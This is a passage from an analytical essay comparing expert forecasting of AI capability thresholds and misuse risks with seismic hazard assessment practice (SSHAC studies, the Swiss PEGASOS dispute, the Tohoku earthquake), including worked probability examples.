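The cybercrime forecasts will be easier to check. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Each forecast assumes a particular rate of progress, so checking it will also require judging which scenario came closest to what happened.

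LEAP has started to repeat its questions. Wave 8, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to do so, with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated questions can show whether panelists change their minds after a surprise. LEAP also collects panelists' written reasons, which came to 1.7 million words in the study by Murphy and colleagues. But a SSHAC team would have to question the people who gave the most important reasons and decide which reasons held up under questioning.

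Reviewers who follow a study from the beginning would probably also have caught a mistake in how LEAP presented its first results before they were published. One question asked panelists to predict a later judgment, not the outcome itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the resulting error, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### From capability to risk

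Some studies ask experts what a capability would lead to, instead of when it will arrive. These estimates are much harder to score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, from March 2025, describes a two-hour pilot about criminals who want to install malware at a large company. The experts started from a 25% chance that the criminals could develop working malware without AI. They then saw five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what that chance would be if each task were the hardest an AI model could solve.

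The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven finished, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining answers implied that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts worked in two groups, and each group settled on its own interpretation. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI model that could solve hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, while developing real malware is messy and requires solving many connected problems. The researchers then averaged the estimates, so neither group had to answer the other's argument.

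In a SSHAC study, both groups would have defended their interpretations at a workshop. The integration team might then have made each interpretation a branch of the logic tree and looked for evidence that favored one of them. The laboratory trial is the kind of evidence the team would need, and in biology it supports something like Group B's view. Hacking may be different because AI can do more of the work itself.

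The pilot also gave experts only 15 minutes per task, and they disagreed about basic points, such as whether the AI model could solve the task once or reliably. One expert estimated 75% on the easiest task, then 30% after the discussion, and gave no written reason for either number. The discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding, or the expert may have deferred to the group.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each of a different cyberattack. For one of them, a ransomware attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI at several levels of ability would change each part of the model. They made two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. The researchers used simulated experts for the other eight models.

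The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They also disagreed more as the AI's assumed ability increased, so the estimates were least certain for the most dangerous models. In seven of the nine attacks, the estimated risk was higher with the AI models of the time than without AI. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

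This study came closer to seismic practice than the pilot did. It broke the problem into parts and carried each expert's uncertainty through to the final result. A specialist checked each of the nine models before the researchers added the effect of AI, and another reviewed the simulated experts' estimates. But these reviews covered only the inputs, while a SSHAC panel reviews the whole study.

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was much larger, with 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at more than 10% for 18 of 24 risks. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, or 12% with practical precautions.

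These numbers are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. A single risk in the Delphi study has a higher probability than LEAP's estimate of roughly 15% for any AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage over a similar period. The Delphi figures are higher partly because they also count severe damage to democracy or privacy, and because they are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. The Delphi experts also rated only risks within their own specialties, and people who specialize in a risk may be especially worried about it.

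If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and the experts never estimated a combined probability. A SSHAC team would have to estimate that probability. The researchers suggest that structured disagreement, such as adversarial collaboration, might resolve disputes that the Delphi method could not. A SSHAC workshop between proponents has a similar purpose.

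### Language models as experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and the coordinator of a Delphi study with language models. Each simulated expert had a different professional background, such as malware analysis or threat intelligence.

To test accuracy, researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking test and had a panel of five simulated experts estimate it from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98 on three tests. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average.

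This is impressive, but easier than forecasting a threshold crossing. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one test and below zero on the other two. The simulated experts had relied largely on what they knew about particular AI models, and nobody knows such things about a model that doesn't exist yet. On one test, the error was largest when the hidden agent was better than all the others, and a forecast of a dangerous capability always involves a model like that.

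The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow to use without adjustment. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

The comparison with human experts gave mixed results:

- On the malware questions from the March 2025 pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.
- On the ransomware study, the simulated experts matched the human medians for probabilities but not for the number of attackers or attempts. Murray and colleagues had found that their own simulated experts often gave lower estimates for such quantities and were less uncertain than people.
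- On a 2019 study of ice sheets, the simulated experts' median contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human figure. For 2300, the two language models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Agreement was therefore best close to known data and worst for distant extrapolations. The simulated experts were also less diverse than their assigned backgrounds suggest. In the first round of the ransomware study, experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and after feedback they differed by only 0.5. Experts with the same background but different underlying models still differed by 4.4 points. A team that wants several opinions should use several language models, though these may also have learned the same mistaken expectations from the same published texts.

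AI systems built for forecasting do well on ordinary questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered different questions from the AI systems, in 2024 and under severe time pressure, so the comparison is partly an extrapolation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers the result settled for ordinary questions but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. Each path of a logic tree is a conditional forecast.

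### Which errors a SSHAC study could have prevented

No study described here had experts defend rival models before impartial evaluators, a single team integrate those models, and reviewers follow the work until they wrote a closing letter.

| Study | Closest to SSHAC practice | What a SSHAC study would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, biorisk survey | Researchers measured the capability | Measurement before the forecasts |
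| Parry and colleagues, trial forecasts | A second estimate after new data | Debate about what the trial could and couldn't show |
| Epoch AI, survey for 2025 | A public record of errors | Informed evaluators with a shared database |
| LEAP | Written reasons and repeated questions | Questioning of the people who gave the reasons |
| *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* | Discussion between private estimates | Both groups' interpretations in one logic tree |
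| Murray and colleagues | An explicit model with uncertainty | Review of the whole study |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Three rounds with shared reasons | One distribution that a team has to defend |
| Lorenz and Fritz | A complete record that others can rerun | Human evaluators who answer for the result |

The virology error looks the most preventable. The researchers ran AI models on the test only after seeing the forecasts. A SSHAC team would have gathered such data for its first workshop, and the NRC's rule against guessing what a project could measure would have applied. Testing the best models of late 2024 would at least have shown how much improvement was still needed. The experts would probably still have predicted too late a date, because o3 was not yet on general release, but an error of more than five years seems very unlikely.

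Continuous review would mainly help with badly worded questions. Ambiguous wording affected LEAP's first report, the malware pilot and the simulated experts. In the ransomware study, the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

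A SSHAC team would have put Todd's two trends on separate branches of a logic tree. Suppose the old trend implies a test score of 30% by some date and the new trend implies 90%. A forecaster who splits the difference predicts 60%, which neither trend supports. With separate branches, a company would have seen a substantial chance of the fast outcome. The average would still have been too low, but the published range would have included the true result.

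The mathematics error is more worrying because nearly everyone made it. Workshops can't bring out a model that nobody defends, and reviewers from the same field would probably have had the same expectations. A team might have invited someone with Schmidt's view but then rejected that view as indefensible, in which case the NRC's rule against token weights would have given it zero weight. The rule keeps bad models out of a study, but it can also exclude the right answer in a field where informed people have repeatedly been too cautious.

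The record supports adjusting forecasts toward faster progress for scores on tests that computers can mark, such as mathematics and programming. There is much less support for adjusting forecasts of how those scores translate into practical ability. The laboratory trial and *AI 2027* show errors in the other direction, and adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have made the trial forecasts even worse. This difference is another reason to have separate teams forecast test scores and their translation into practical ability.

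The team for test scores could add a branch that assumes faster growth than any proponent's model. In the worked example, the shortest doubling time was 3 months, and the mean chance of a crossing within 12 months was 20%. Giving a 2-month doubling time a weight of 0.1, and reducing the other weights by a tenth, raises that chance to 25%. No expert would have argued for this branch, so the team would have to justify it from the record of past errors. The reviewers might reasonably ask for the same calculation without it.

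## Documented failures in seismic practice

Following the SSHAC process does not guarantee a usable result. The Swiss nuclear regulator rejected the hazard results of a Level 4 study, the most demanding kind, after more than five years of work. The regulator, the project's leaders and a risk analyst at one of the plants all put their arguments in writing, so readers can see what went wrong and what is still in dispute.

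### PEGASOS and its critics

In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, told the owners of the country's nuclear plants to re-estimate their earthquake hazard and fully quantify the uncertainty. The existing study dated from 1975. The owners responded with PEGASOS, which ran from 2000 to 2004 and covered the Beznau, Gösgen, Leibstadt and Mühleberg sites. Its final report is *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004).

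The regulator gave a mostly favorable verdict but thought the results might be too widely spread. ENSI (2015) later explained that this was mainly because separate groups of experts had assessed the shaking of rock and of the soil above it.

Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, argued in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (2005) that the process can greatly overestimate the hazard where earthquakes are rare, because nothing stops uncertainties from accumulating. He added that the preliminary results had failed all his benchmark tests.

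In his lecture *Expert Judgement Methods*, Klügel (2005) complained that the resulting probability distributions were too flat to support a decision. He suggested that a plant could skip the analysis, ask experts for an upper and a lower limit, and treat every value in between as equally likely. He wanted observations to be able to constrain the experts' judgments, a requirement Cooke calls empirical control.

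Ten seismologists and engineers, three of whom had also written the PEGASOS report, replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). They objected that Klügel had attacked a report that readers could not yet see. They also denied that his tests were validations, arguing that he had only made other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, and that their varying results had no particular significance.

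They had a point, since a disagreement between two calculations doesn't show which is wrong. But Klügel was right that added uncertainty raises the mean hazard. If all the uncertainty comes from the ground-motion model, a formula that Aldama-Bustos and Douglas use can be rearranged to give

R = e^(kσ²/2)

R is the shaking on the mean hazard curve divided by the shaking on the median curve at the same yearly frequency. The symbol σ is the uncertainty in the logarithm of the shaking, and k is the steepness of the hazard curve on logarithmic scales, typically 1.5 to 3.5. When k is 2.5, the shaking on the mean curve is 12% higher than on the median curve if σ is 0.3, and 57% higher if σ is 0.6.

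In *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015), who led the project that later refined PEGASOS, acknowledge that the original study counted some uncertainty about the soil twice, so part of the reported uncertainty was not real. They also list among their improvements the removal of a threefold overprediction of the shaking from Swiss earthquakes of magnitude 3. Earthquakes that small don't threaten a reactor, but Klügel had asked for this kind of check against data.

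Neither correction proves that PEGASOS's overall uncertainty was far too large. A 2024 comparison by Douglas and others, which Aldama-Bustos and Douglas summarize, found that national and regional studies gave about as much uncertainty for Beznau as PEGASOS and its successor did.

An AI study could easily make the double-counting mistake if one team forecasts test scores and another judges how scores translate into danger. Suppose each team has its own uncertainty of 0.3, on a logarithmic scale, and adds 0.4 because tests may not reflect real work. The total is √(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.71, but it should be 0.58, because both teams added the same doubt about tests and it should count only once. With a central crossing date 24 months away, the mistake moves the 5th percentile from about 9 months to 7.5. If two teams give the same reason for widening their ranges, they may be double-counting.

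### The refinement project

In September 2008 the plant owners began a second project to narrow the spread with new data and models. They wanted stable, long-lasting results and strong assurance that the regulator would accept them, according to their association, swissnuclear (2024). Most of the effort went into ground motion and local soil. The owners had new boreholes drilled at all four sites, and the ground-motion experts selected ten published equations and developed new Swiss models.

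Much of this was original research, and it took far longer than planned. ENSI reports that the research phase lasted until mid-2011 and left less time to evaluate and integrate the models. Two ground-motion experts resigned midway, and the project found only one replacement. Even in the evaluation phase, the remaining experts struggled to stop acting as proponents. The project reported in December 2013.

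Meanwhile, there was an argument about which hazard figures the plants should use. In *EU stress test*, a list of questions for a public meeting, Kuehni (2012) accused the regulator of postponing safety assessments based on PEGASOS while the plant owners refined the numbers. Several periodic safety reviews had finished in the meantime using the old figures.

The regulator, ENSI, gives a different account. Its *Neubestimmung der Erdbebengefährdung an den Kernkraftwerkstandorten in der Schweiz* (2016) says that ENSI used PEGASOS as the basis for measures to improve earthquake safety. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, ENSI also ordered new safety checks without waiting for the refinement project to finish. The owners calculated provisional figures. swissnuclear's *Intermediate Hazard Results* (2011) based these on the best data and models available on May 31. Gösgen used the higher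 PEGASOS figures instead.

Both accounts can be true, because the provisional figures came seven years after PEGASOS. The danger for an AI company is that it will treat the revision of a forecast as a reason to wait. If the company in the worked example waits six months for a better forecast before it starts securing its systems, the mean chance that it finishes too late rises from 20% to 43%. The study plan should therefore specify that the latest complete forecast applies until a new one replaces it.

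### Why ENSI rejected the results

In its final review, ENSI accepted the models of ground motion and soil response. But it found the earthquake-source part deficient, so it could not accept the hazard results that depended on that part.

The trouble began when the project planned its work as if the sources were nearly finished. Four expert teams would keep their maps of earthquake zones and update the earthquake rates to fit a new catalog of past Swiss earthquakes. Everyone expected the update to have little effect. The regulator agreed to the plan but warned that the project would have to check whether this was true. Six of the regulator's nine suggestions for improving PEGASOS had concerned the sources or their links to other parts of the model.

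The new catalog made a large difference. Among other changes, it lowered the magnitudes of all but the smaller earthquakes by 0.1. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, this shift alone reduces the rate of earthquakes above a given magnitude by 1 − 10^(−0.1), or about a fifth. Few measurements above magnitude 4 supported the shift, and the project made its effect on the hazard clear only in the final report.

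The experts also had no chance to reconsider. They finished their work in 2011 but first saw the total earthquake rates implied by their choices at the project's closing meeting in May 2013. In PEGASOS, the experts had discussed plots of such rates at a workshop. ENSI repeatedly asked for the experts to reassess the seismic sources, but the managers refused, saying the project was only a refinement.

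The four teams' final estimates of the largest possible earthquake in the zone around Leibstadt differed widely. Two teams put more than 90% of the weight on a maximum magnitude below 6.1, while a third team's distribution began at 6 and the fourth's peaked at 7. The spread between the teams' earthquake rates was also about twice as wide as in PEGASOS, although this project was meant to reduce uncertainty.

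ENSI thought the rates were also too low. It compared the average time between earthquakes of about magnitude 6.5:

| Area and source | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 km of Gösgen, PEGASOS | 2,500 to 7,000 years | 3,500 years |
| Within 50 km of Gösgen, refinement project | 4,500 to 25,000 years | 9,000 years |
| Basel, refinement project | 8,000 to 25,000 years | 15,000 years |
| Basel, trenches dug across a fault | Five earthquakes in 11,500 to 13,200 years | 3,000 years |

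The earthquake of about magnitude 6.6 that damaged Basel in 1356 is, on its own, weak evidence against the project's average of one such earthquake every 15,000 years. If such earthquakes occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in the past thousand years is about 6%. The trenches are much harder to reconcile with that rate, because it implies only about a 0.14% chance of five or more earthquakes in 12,000 years. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether geologists interpreted the trenches correctly.

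AI data can change as the Swiss catalog did. METR, for example, revised its tasks in January 2026. If a revision reduces every measured time horizon by a fifth and the horizon doubles every four months, the crossing date moves later by 4 × log₂(1.25), or 1.3 months. That shift is small, but a revision could also change the doubling time. The plan should require the team to reopen any supposedly settled part of the model that starts to change the result, and it should reserve money and time for that work.

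### The project's reply

Abrahamson and Coppersmith, who led the project's technical work, rejected almost all of this in October 2015. Coppersmith had been on the committee that wrote the original SSHAC guidelines.

| Subject | ENSI's objection | The project's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The experts saw the total earthquake rates two years too late | They had studied the catalog problem since 2009 and seen how their choices affected the hazard. The later plots were only for comparing teams |
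| Maximum magnitude | Teams that all represent the informed community should overlap more | Each team has to defend its own model, and the teams' zones have different boundaries |
| Basel | The rates conflict with the trenches | The size of prehistoric earthquakes is very uncertain, and the teams gave the trench evidence some weight |
| Catalogs | The old catalog and others should have been alternatives in the logic tree | A new catalog replaces an old one, and the model already included the uncertainty in each magnitude |
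| Reviewers | A regulator has to decide whether a study is acceptable | Reviewers may judge the experts' reasons but may not substitute their own interpretations |

The project has the better argument about catalogs, because giving weight to the old version of a data set that its makers have corrected would be like keeping a discredited model in the logic tree. Its point about overlap is also reasonable, since the NRC's 2012 guidance had replaced the "community" wording that ENSI relied on. But teams studying the same region from the same database should be able to explain why one rules out what another considers likely.

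ENSI's case is stronger on feedback. Years of sensitivity tests on individual choices do not show experts what those choices imply together. The project's leaders also argued that experts should not be "result driven". That is a good reason to hide the final hazard from them, but a weaker reason to withhold earthquake rates, which the experts could have compared with evidence such as the trenches.

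In spring 2015, ENSI questioned the source experts directly to test its own conclusions, and it still had doubts after hearing their answers. The NRC is confident that regulators will accept properly conducted studies, but that is little help when a regulator disputes that a study was properly conducted.

Part of the dispute was avoidable. ENSI applied the 1997 guidelines, as Swiss rules required, while the project relied on lessons from later studies that the NRC had included in its 2012 guidance. The project's first plan didn't mention a SSHAC level. An AI study would risk a similar dispute if its reviewers and integration team had not agreed by the first workshop on what would justify a rejection.

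### The hybrid model

ENSI still needed hazard figures, so in July 2015 it began its own calculations. These kept the project's ground-motion and soil models but took the earthquake sources from a new model by the Swiss Seismological Service. ENSI found that the hybrid gave higher results than either of the models it combined. In May 2016 it ordered the plants to use the hybrid's results and to update their safety analyses in stages by September 2020.

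Combining parts of two models can give a higher result than either model gives alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has a source factor of 0.9 and a ground-motion factor of 1.1, and the other has the reverse. Each model's factors multiply to 0.99, but multiplying the two higher factors gives 1.21. Something like this probably happened in Switzerland.

This weakens one of the project's best arguments. Abrahamson and Coppersmith had pointed out that their results agreed remarkably well with the Seismological Service's, and concluded that any faults in the source model had little effect. If the two models agreed because their differences canceled out, the agreement is weak evidence for either source model. The hybrid may also be flawed, because its two halves may define magnitude differently. ENSI had asked for checks that the definitions were consistent.

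Two AI forecasts can also agree only because their differences cancel out. One forecaster might think the threshold is 3 doublings away and that each takes 8 months, while another expects 6 doublings of 4 months each. Both predict a crossing in 24 months. But if the first is right about the number of doublings and the second about how long each takes, the crossing is only 12 months away. A team should therefore compare the forecasts' inputs before treating their agreement as confirmation.

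The increase was modest. *Methods for evaluating the significance and importance of differences* (2023) distinguishes whether a difference between hazard models is scientifically significant, given the large uncertainties, from whether it matters in practice. The difference between the hybrid and the project's results may well not be scientifically significant, but it mattered in practice because the plants had to redo their safety analyses. In AI, a change in a forecast from 9% to 11% could matter in the same way if a company has promised to act at 10%.

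The plants' risk analysts found another problem when they used the results of the two projects. Klügel (2016), in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA*, argued that a meaningful risk analysis also requires the duration of strong shaking, and that future studies should give the joint probability of its strength and duration. Similarly, a company securing its systems may need to know how much it costs to carry out an attack with an AI model, as well as when such an attack will first succeed. If the people who will use a forecast can't complete their own calculations using mock results, the forecasting team has probably planned the wrong output.

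### Thirty studies compared

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas collected thirty hazard studies for individual sites, nearly all of them nuclear. Sixteen did not follow the SSHAC guidelines. Of the other fourteen, one was at Level 1, three at Level 2, seven at Level 3 and three at Level 4. The researchers used four measures of the epistemic uncertainty in each study's results.

| Metric | Calculation | Usual values |
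|---|---|---|
| σhaz | Standard deviation of a lognormal distribution fitted to the fractiles | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Unc | 100 × log₁₀ of the 84th fractile divided by the 16th | 30 to 50 |
| σµ | √(2 ln R / k), the earlier formula solved for σ | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| R | Mean divided by median | 1.0 to 1.5 |

They prefer σhaz because it measures the width of the distribution most directly. At the usual values, the shaking at the 84th fractile is 1.8 to 3.3 times the shaking at the 16th. The first two metrics are almost interchangeable. R is a poor measure of uncertainty because it mostly reflects how lopsided the distribution is, so a few extreme branches can change it a lot.

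The SSHAC level made little difference to the amount of uncertainty. Level 3 studies had slightly more uncertainty on average than non-SSHAC studies and were more consistent with each other, especially for slow shaking (a period of about one second). But the non-SSHAC studies would be about as consistent without two outliers. These were Livermore's old study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which had about twice the average uncertainty, and a 2022 study of the Koeberg plant in South Africa.

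Some sites have a study of each kind. At Koeberg, an enhanced Level 2 study two years later gave a more typical range. At Yucca Mountain, σhaz for slow shaking rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary study to 0.5 in the Level 4 study that followed. The process may therefore make extreme results more typical, whether they start out high or low, but two sites are too few to establish this.

The Level 3 studies may also be consistent for other reasons. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that many of them used a single "backbone" equation for ground motion, which tends to produce less scatter for slow shaking. They also warn that teams could anchor on the uncertainty in earlier studies, in which case the results would be consistent because teams imitated each other.

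A typical amount of uncertainty does not show that a study is sound. The Swiss refinement project, one of the three Level 4 studies in the database, has a spread that looks ordinary, but the regulator, ENSI, rejected its results. ENSI's main complaint was that the project had not examined its earthquake sources in enough depth, which the width of a distribution doesn't reveal.

The method would still be useful in AI. In the worked example, the central crossing dates run from 15 months at the 16th fractile to 30 months at the 84th, so the equivalent of σhaz is ln(30/15)/2, or 0.35. No collection of AI studies exists to compare this with, and borrowing the seismic range of 0.3 to 0.6 would be a mistake. But if every team published the figure, a later team whose range was half as wide as the others' would know that it needed to explain the difference.

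### The Tohoku earthquake

Probably the most famous failure of hazard estimates involved the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck off the Tohoku region of northeastern Japan on March 11, 2011. The estimates did not come from a SSHAC study. More than 18,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami, which also disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

Japan's official hazard maps had not allowed for a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, where one struck in 2011. The government's forecasters had divided the offshore plate boundary into segments and assigned each its own typical earthquakes, none much larger than magnitude 8. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 8. The maps were wrong mainly because several segments broke together.

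Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, wrote in *Nature* a month later that the maps had been misleading for decades. The maps put the greatest danger on the coast farther southwest, but every Japanese earthquake since 1979 that had killed ten or more people had struck in areas they rated relatively safe. Seth Stein, Geller and Mian Liu then argued that hazard maps often fail, also citing earthquakes in China and Haiti. They blamed bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck, and called for objective tests of the maps.

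In a 2012 reply, Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda defended the method of calculation. They argued that a wrong maximum magnitude is an error in the input, and that any method will give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Defenders of hazard maps also point out that unlikely events do happen. If 50 regions each have a 2% chance of a large earthquake, there is a 64% chance that at least one region will have one, and critics will naturally look at that region afterwards.

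The reply is right about the mathematics, but that does little to help someone who has to use a map. Choosing the inputs is most of the work in a hazard study, and maximum magnitude was also the input on which the Swiss teams disagreed most visibly. The forecasters had left out the Tohoku earthquake instead of giving it a low probability, so bad luck doesn't explain that failure well either.

Evidence for a larger earthquake was available before 2011. Geologists had found sand that a tsunami carried far inland in the year 869. In 2008 the seismologist Robert McCaffrey argued that the historical record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake at any subduction zone. In the same year, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company referred the question to an engineering society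 for further study. The 2011 tsunami was about as high as the company had calculated.

A SSHAC team would have had to hear McCaffrey's argument and give written reasons if it rejected it. But the team might still have rejected the argument. The Swiss source teams heard the evidence from the Basel trenches, and most decided it was not a reliable constraint.

Two assumptions behind the Japanese maps have close equivalents in AI. The first is that the largest earthquake on record is close to the largest possible. An AI team makes the same assumption if its fastest branch assumes progress no faster than the fastest yet observed.

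The second assumption is that fault segments break separately. Suppose a team gives AI a 20% chance of crossing each of three thresholds within a year, one for hacking, one for biological weapons and one for automated research. If the crossings are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. If a single advance in training could cause all of them, the chance could be as high as 20%, and a company that had planned for one crossing at a time could face three at once. The team should therefore be wary of any logic tree that has a separate trend for each threshold and no branch connecting them.

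## Objections to the probabilities and to the transfer to AI

The failures in Switzerland and Japan came from particular decisions, which other people might have made better. Some critics make the more basic objection that nobody can check the probabilities in a hazard study, or that the numbers aren't probabilities at all. If they are right, a team could follow every SSHAC rule and still give an AI company a misleading forecast.

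### Checking a hazard study

The guidelines contain no measure of whether a study has captured the center, body and range, and the shaking that matters to a nuclear plant is too rare to test the study's estimates well. Suppose a study estimates that a certain level of shaking has a yearly frequency of 1 in 10,000 at each of the 69 sites that Livermore covered. If the study is right and the sites are independent, there is a 71% chance that none of them shakes that hard in 50 years. If the true frequency is three times the estimate, the chance is still 36%. Fifty years without such shaking would therefore be weak evidence that the study is right.

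The NRC considers heavy use of expert judgment unavoidable because the geology is complex and the data are limited. A reviewer can still find a bad argument by reading the team's reasons, without waiting for an earthquake to expose it. This is a good reason to prefer a well-run study to a careless one, but it doesn't show that well-run studies are accurate.

Seismologists have tried partial tests. MacGillivray describes two initiatives that compare earthquake forecasts with later earthquakes and have found the models increasingly skillful. But most of the data come from small earthquakes, so the results support a hazard study only if large earthquakes behave like small ones, and seismologists disagree about that.

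Zanetti and colleagues explain another test, proposed by Grandori and others in 1998, that compares two models without needing new earthquakes. The analyst assumes that the first model is true and uses it to simulate 1,000 earthquake catalogs, each as short as the real one. The analyst counts how often each model's estimate of the hazard comes within a set margin of the true value, then repeats the process assuming the second model is true. One model may do well only when it is the true one, while the other does fairly well in both cases.

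An AI team could use the same method to compare a steady-trend model with a slowdown model. The team would learn which model's crossing date is less misleading when that model is wrong. But the test covers only the models on the team's list.

### Frequencies and probabilities

Robert Geller, who criticized Japan's hazard maps after the Tohoku earthquake, later criticized PSHA more broadly. In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) argue that the method confuses frequencies with probabilities. An earthquake catalog shows how often earthquakes have occurred. In their view, it supports a probability of future earthquakes only if a random process, like throwing dice, produces them, and that assumption needs evidence.

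They consider three kinds of evidence that could support a random model of earthquakes. Physics might show that earthquakes are random, as quantum mechanics does for some events, or the model might describe the data well or predict successfully. They find that PSHA has none of these. In a catalog of 20,547 Italian earthquakes since 1981, they found strong clustering. The longer it had been since the last earthquake, the longer the expected wait for the next. This contradicts the usual random model, which assumes that the expected wait doesn't depend on the time since the last earthquake.

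Analysts often delete aftershocks so that a catalog fits the model better. Mulargia and colleagues object that this removes the main feature of the data, and that aftershocks can be destructive too.

The critics don't think logic trees solve the problem. A logic tree may work for a machine with a few well-understood parts, but they see no evidence that it is meaningful for earthquakes. They add that calculations with Newton's law of gravitation don't require expert opinion.

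Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, answered earlier criticism by Geller and others. They argued that the critics had confused observations of earthquakes with calculations of ground motion. They also warned that abandoning PSHA would have important consequences because so much engineering depends on it. This dependence is a reason to be cautious about abandoning PSHA, but it isn't evidence that its estimates are right.

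Clustering is also a limited problem, because it doesn't change the average yearly rate, which is what a hazard curve shows. Suppose a region averages ten damaging earthquakes per thousand years. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 39%. If they always come in close pairs, it is 22%, but the average rate is the same. Deleting destructive aftershocks is more serious because it lowers that rate.

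The main defense of the probabilities comes from decision theory. MacGillivray notes that many of the harshest critics accept probabilities only as long-run frequencies, whereas risk analysis is rooted in Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. Suppose an AI company can spend $10 million to prevent a $200 million loss that would follow a threshold crossing. Spending makes sense if the chance of a crossing is above 5%. The company has to choose, so it will act as though the chance is above or below 5% even if it refuses to name a number.

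Degrees of belief also have to be consistent with one another. Someone might pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a crossing happens within a year, and 80 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. That person has paid $1.10 and is sure to get back only $1. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to show that beliefs should follow the rules of probability.

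This defense shows that a decision maker needs something like a probability, but not that the experts have a good one. One team could give a 5% chance of a crossing and another 50% without either being inconsistent. Mulargia and colleagues quote the hydrologist Vít Klemeš, who thought that wrong numbers presented as good estimates generally lead to worse decisions than admitting that no good estimate is possible.

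False confidence can do harm. According to MacGillivray, China's leaders once saw short-term earthquake prediction as faster and cheaper than improving buildings, and the prediction program probably drew resources away from safer construction. A hazard study doesn't try to predict individual earthquakes as that program did, but a government could make a similar mistake by paying for an AI forecast instead of better security.

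Mulargia and colleagues would fix the obviously weak buildings first and design others to fail gently. An AI company can likewise fix basic security flaws without a forecast, since the work is useful whenever a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. For slower and more expensive precautions, the company needs a rough idea of timing.

### The meaning of a branch weight

The arithmetic of a logic tree makes sense if each weight is the probability that a model is true. But hardly anyone believes that any model of earthquakes or AI progress is exactly true, so by that definition every weight should be close to zero.

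Analysts have therefore offered other interpretations. Zanetti and colleagues mention two, in which the weight is the probability that a model is the best available or that it is the one people should use. MacGillivray reports Marzocchi and Jordan's argument that the "best available" reading also deals with incomplete trees, because one of the models on the list must be the best of them, however short the list is.

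This makes the weights defensible but weakens the forecast, because even the best available model can give incorrect probabilities. For example, a 5-month doubling time could be the best model available and still give a crossing date that is much too early because of a chip shortage that every model omits.

The choice of interpretation can also change the weights. Page and Carlson criticized an early Californian earthquake forecast for giving more weight to models with more data, because the amount of data is weak evidence of whether a model is true. MacGillivray thinks the same practice is reasonable if the weight means "best available". In AI, this practice would give more weight to the time-horizon trend, since METR has measured many AI models, and less to an argument that a slowdown is coming. If one evaluator weights models by how likely they are to be true and another by whether they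 are the best available, the average of their weights has no clear meaning. The team leader has to choose one interpretation before anyone assigns weights.

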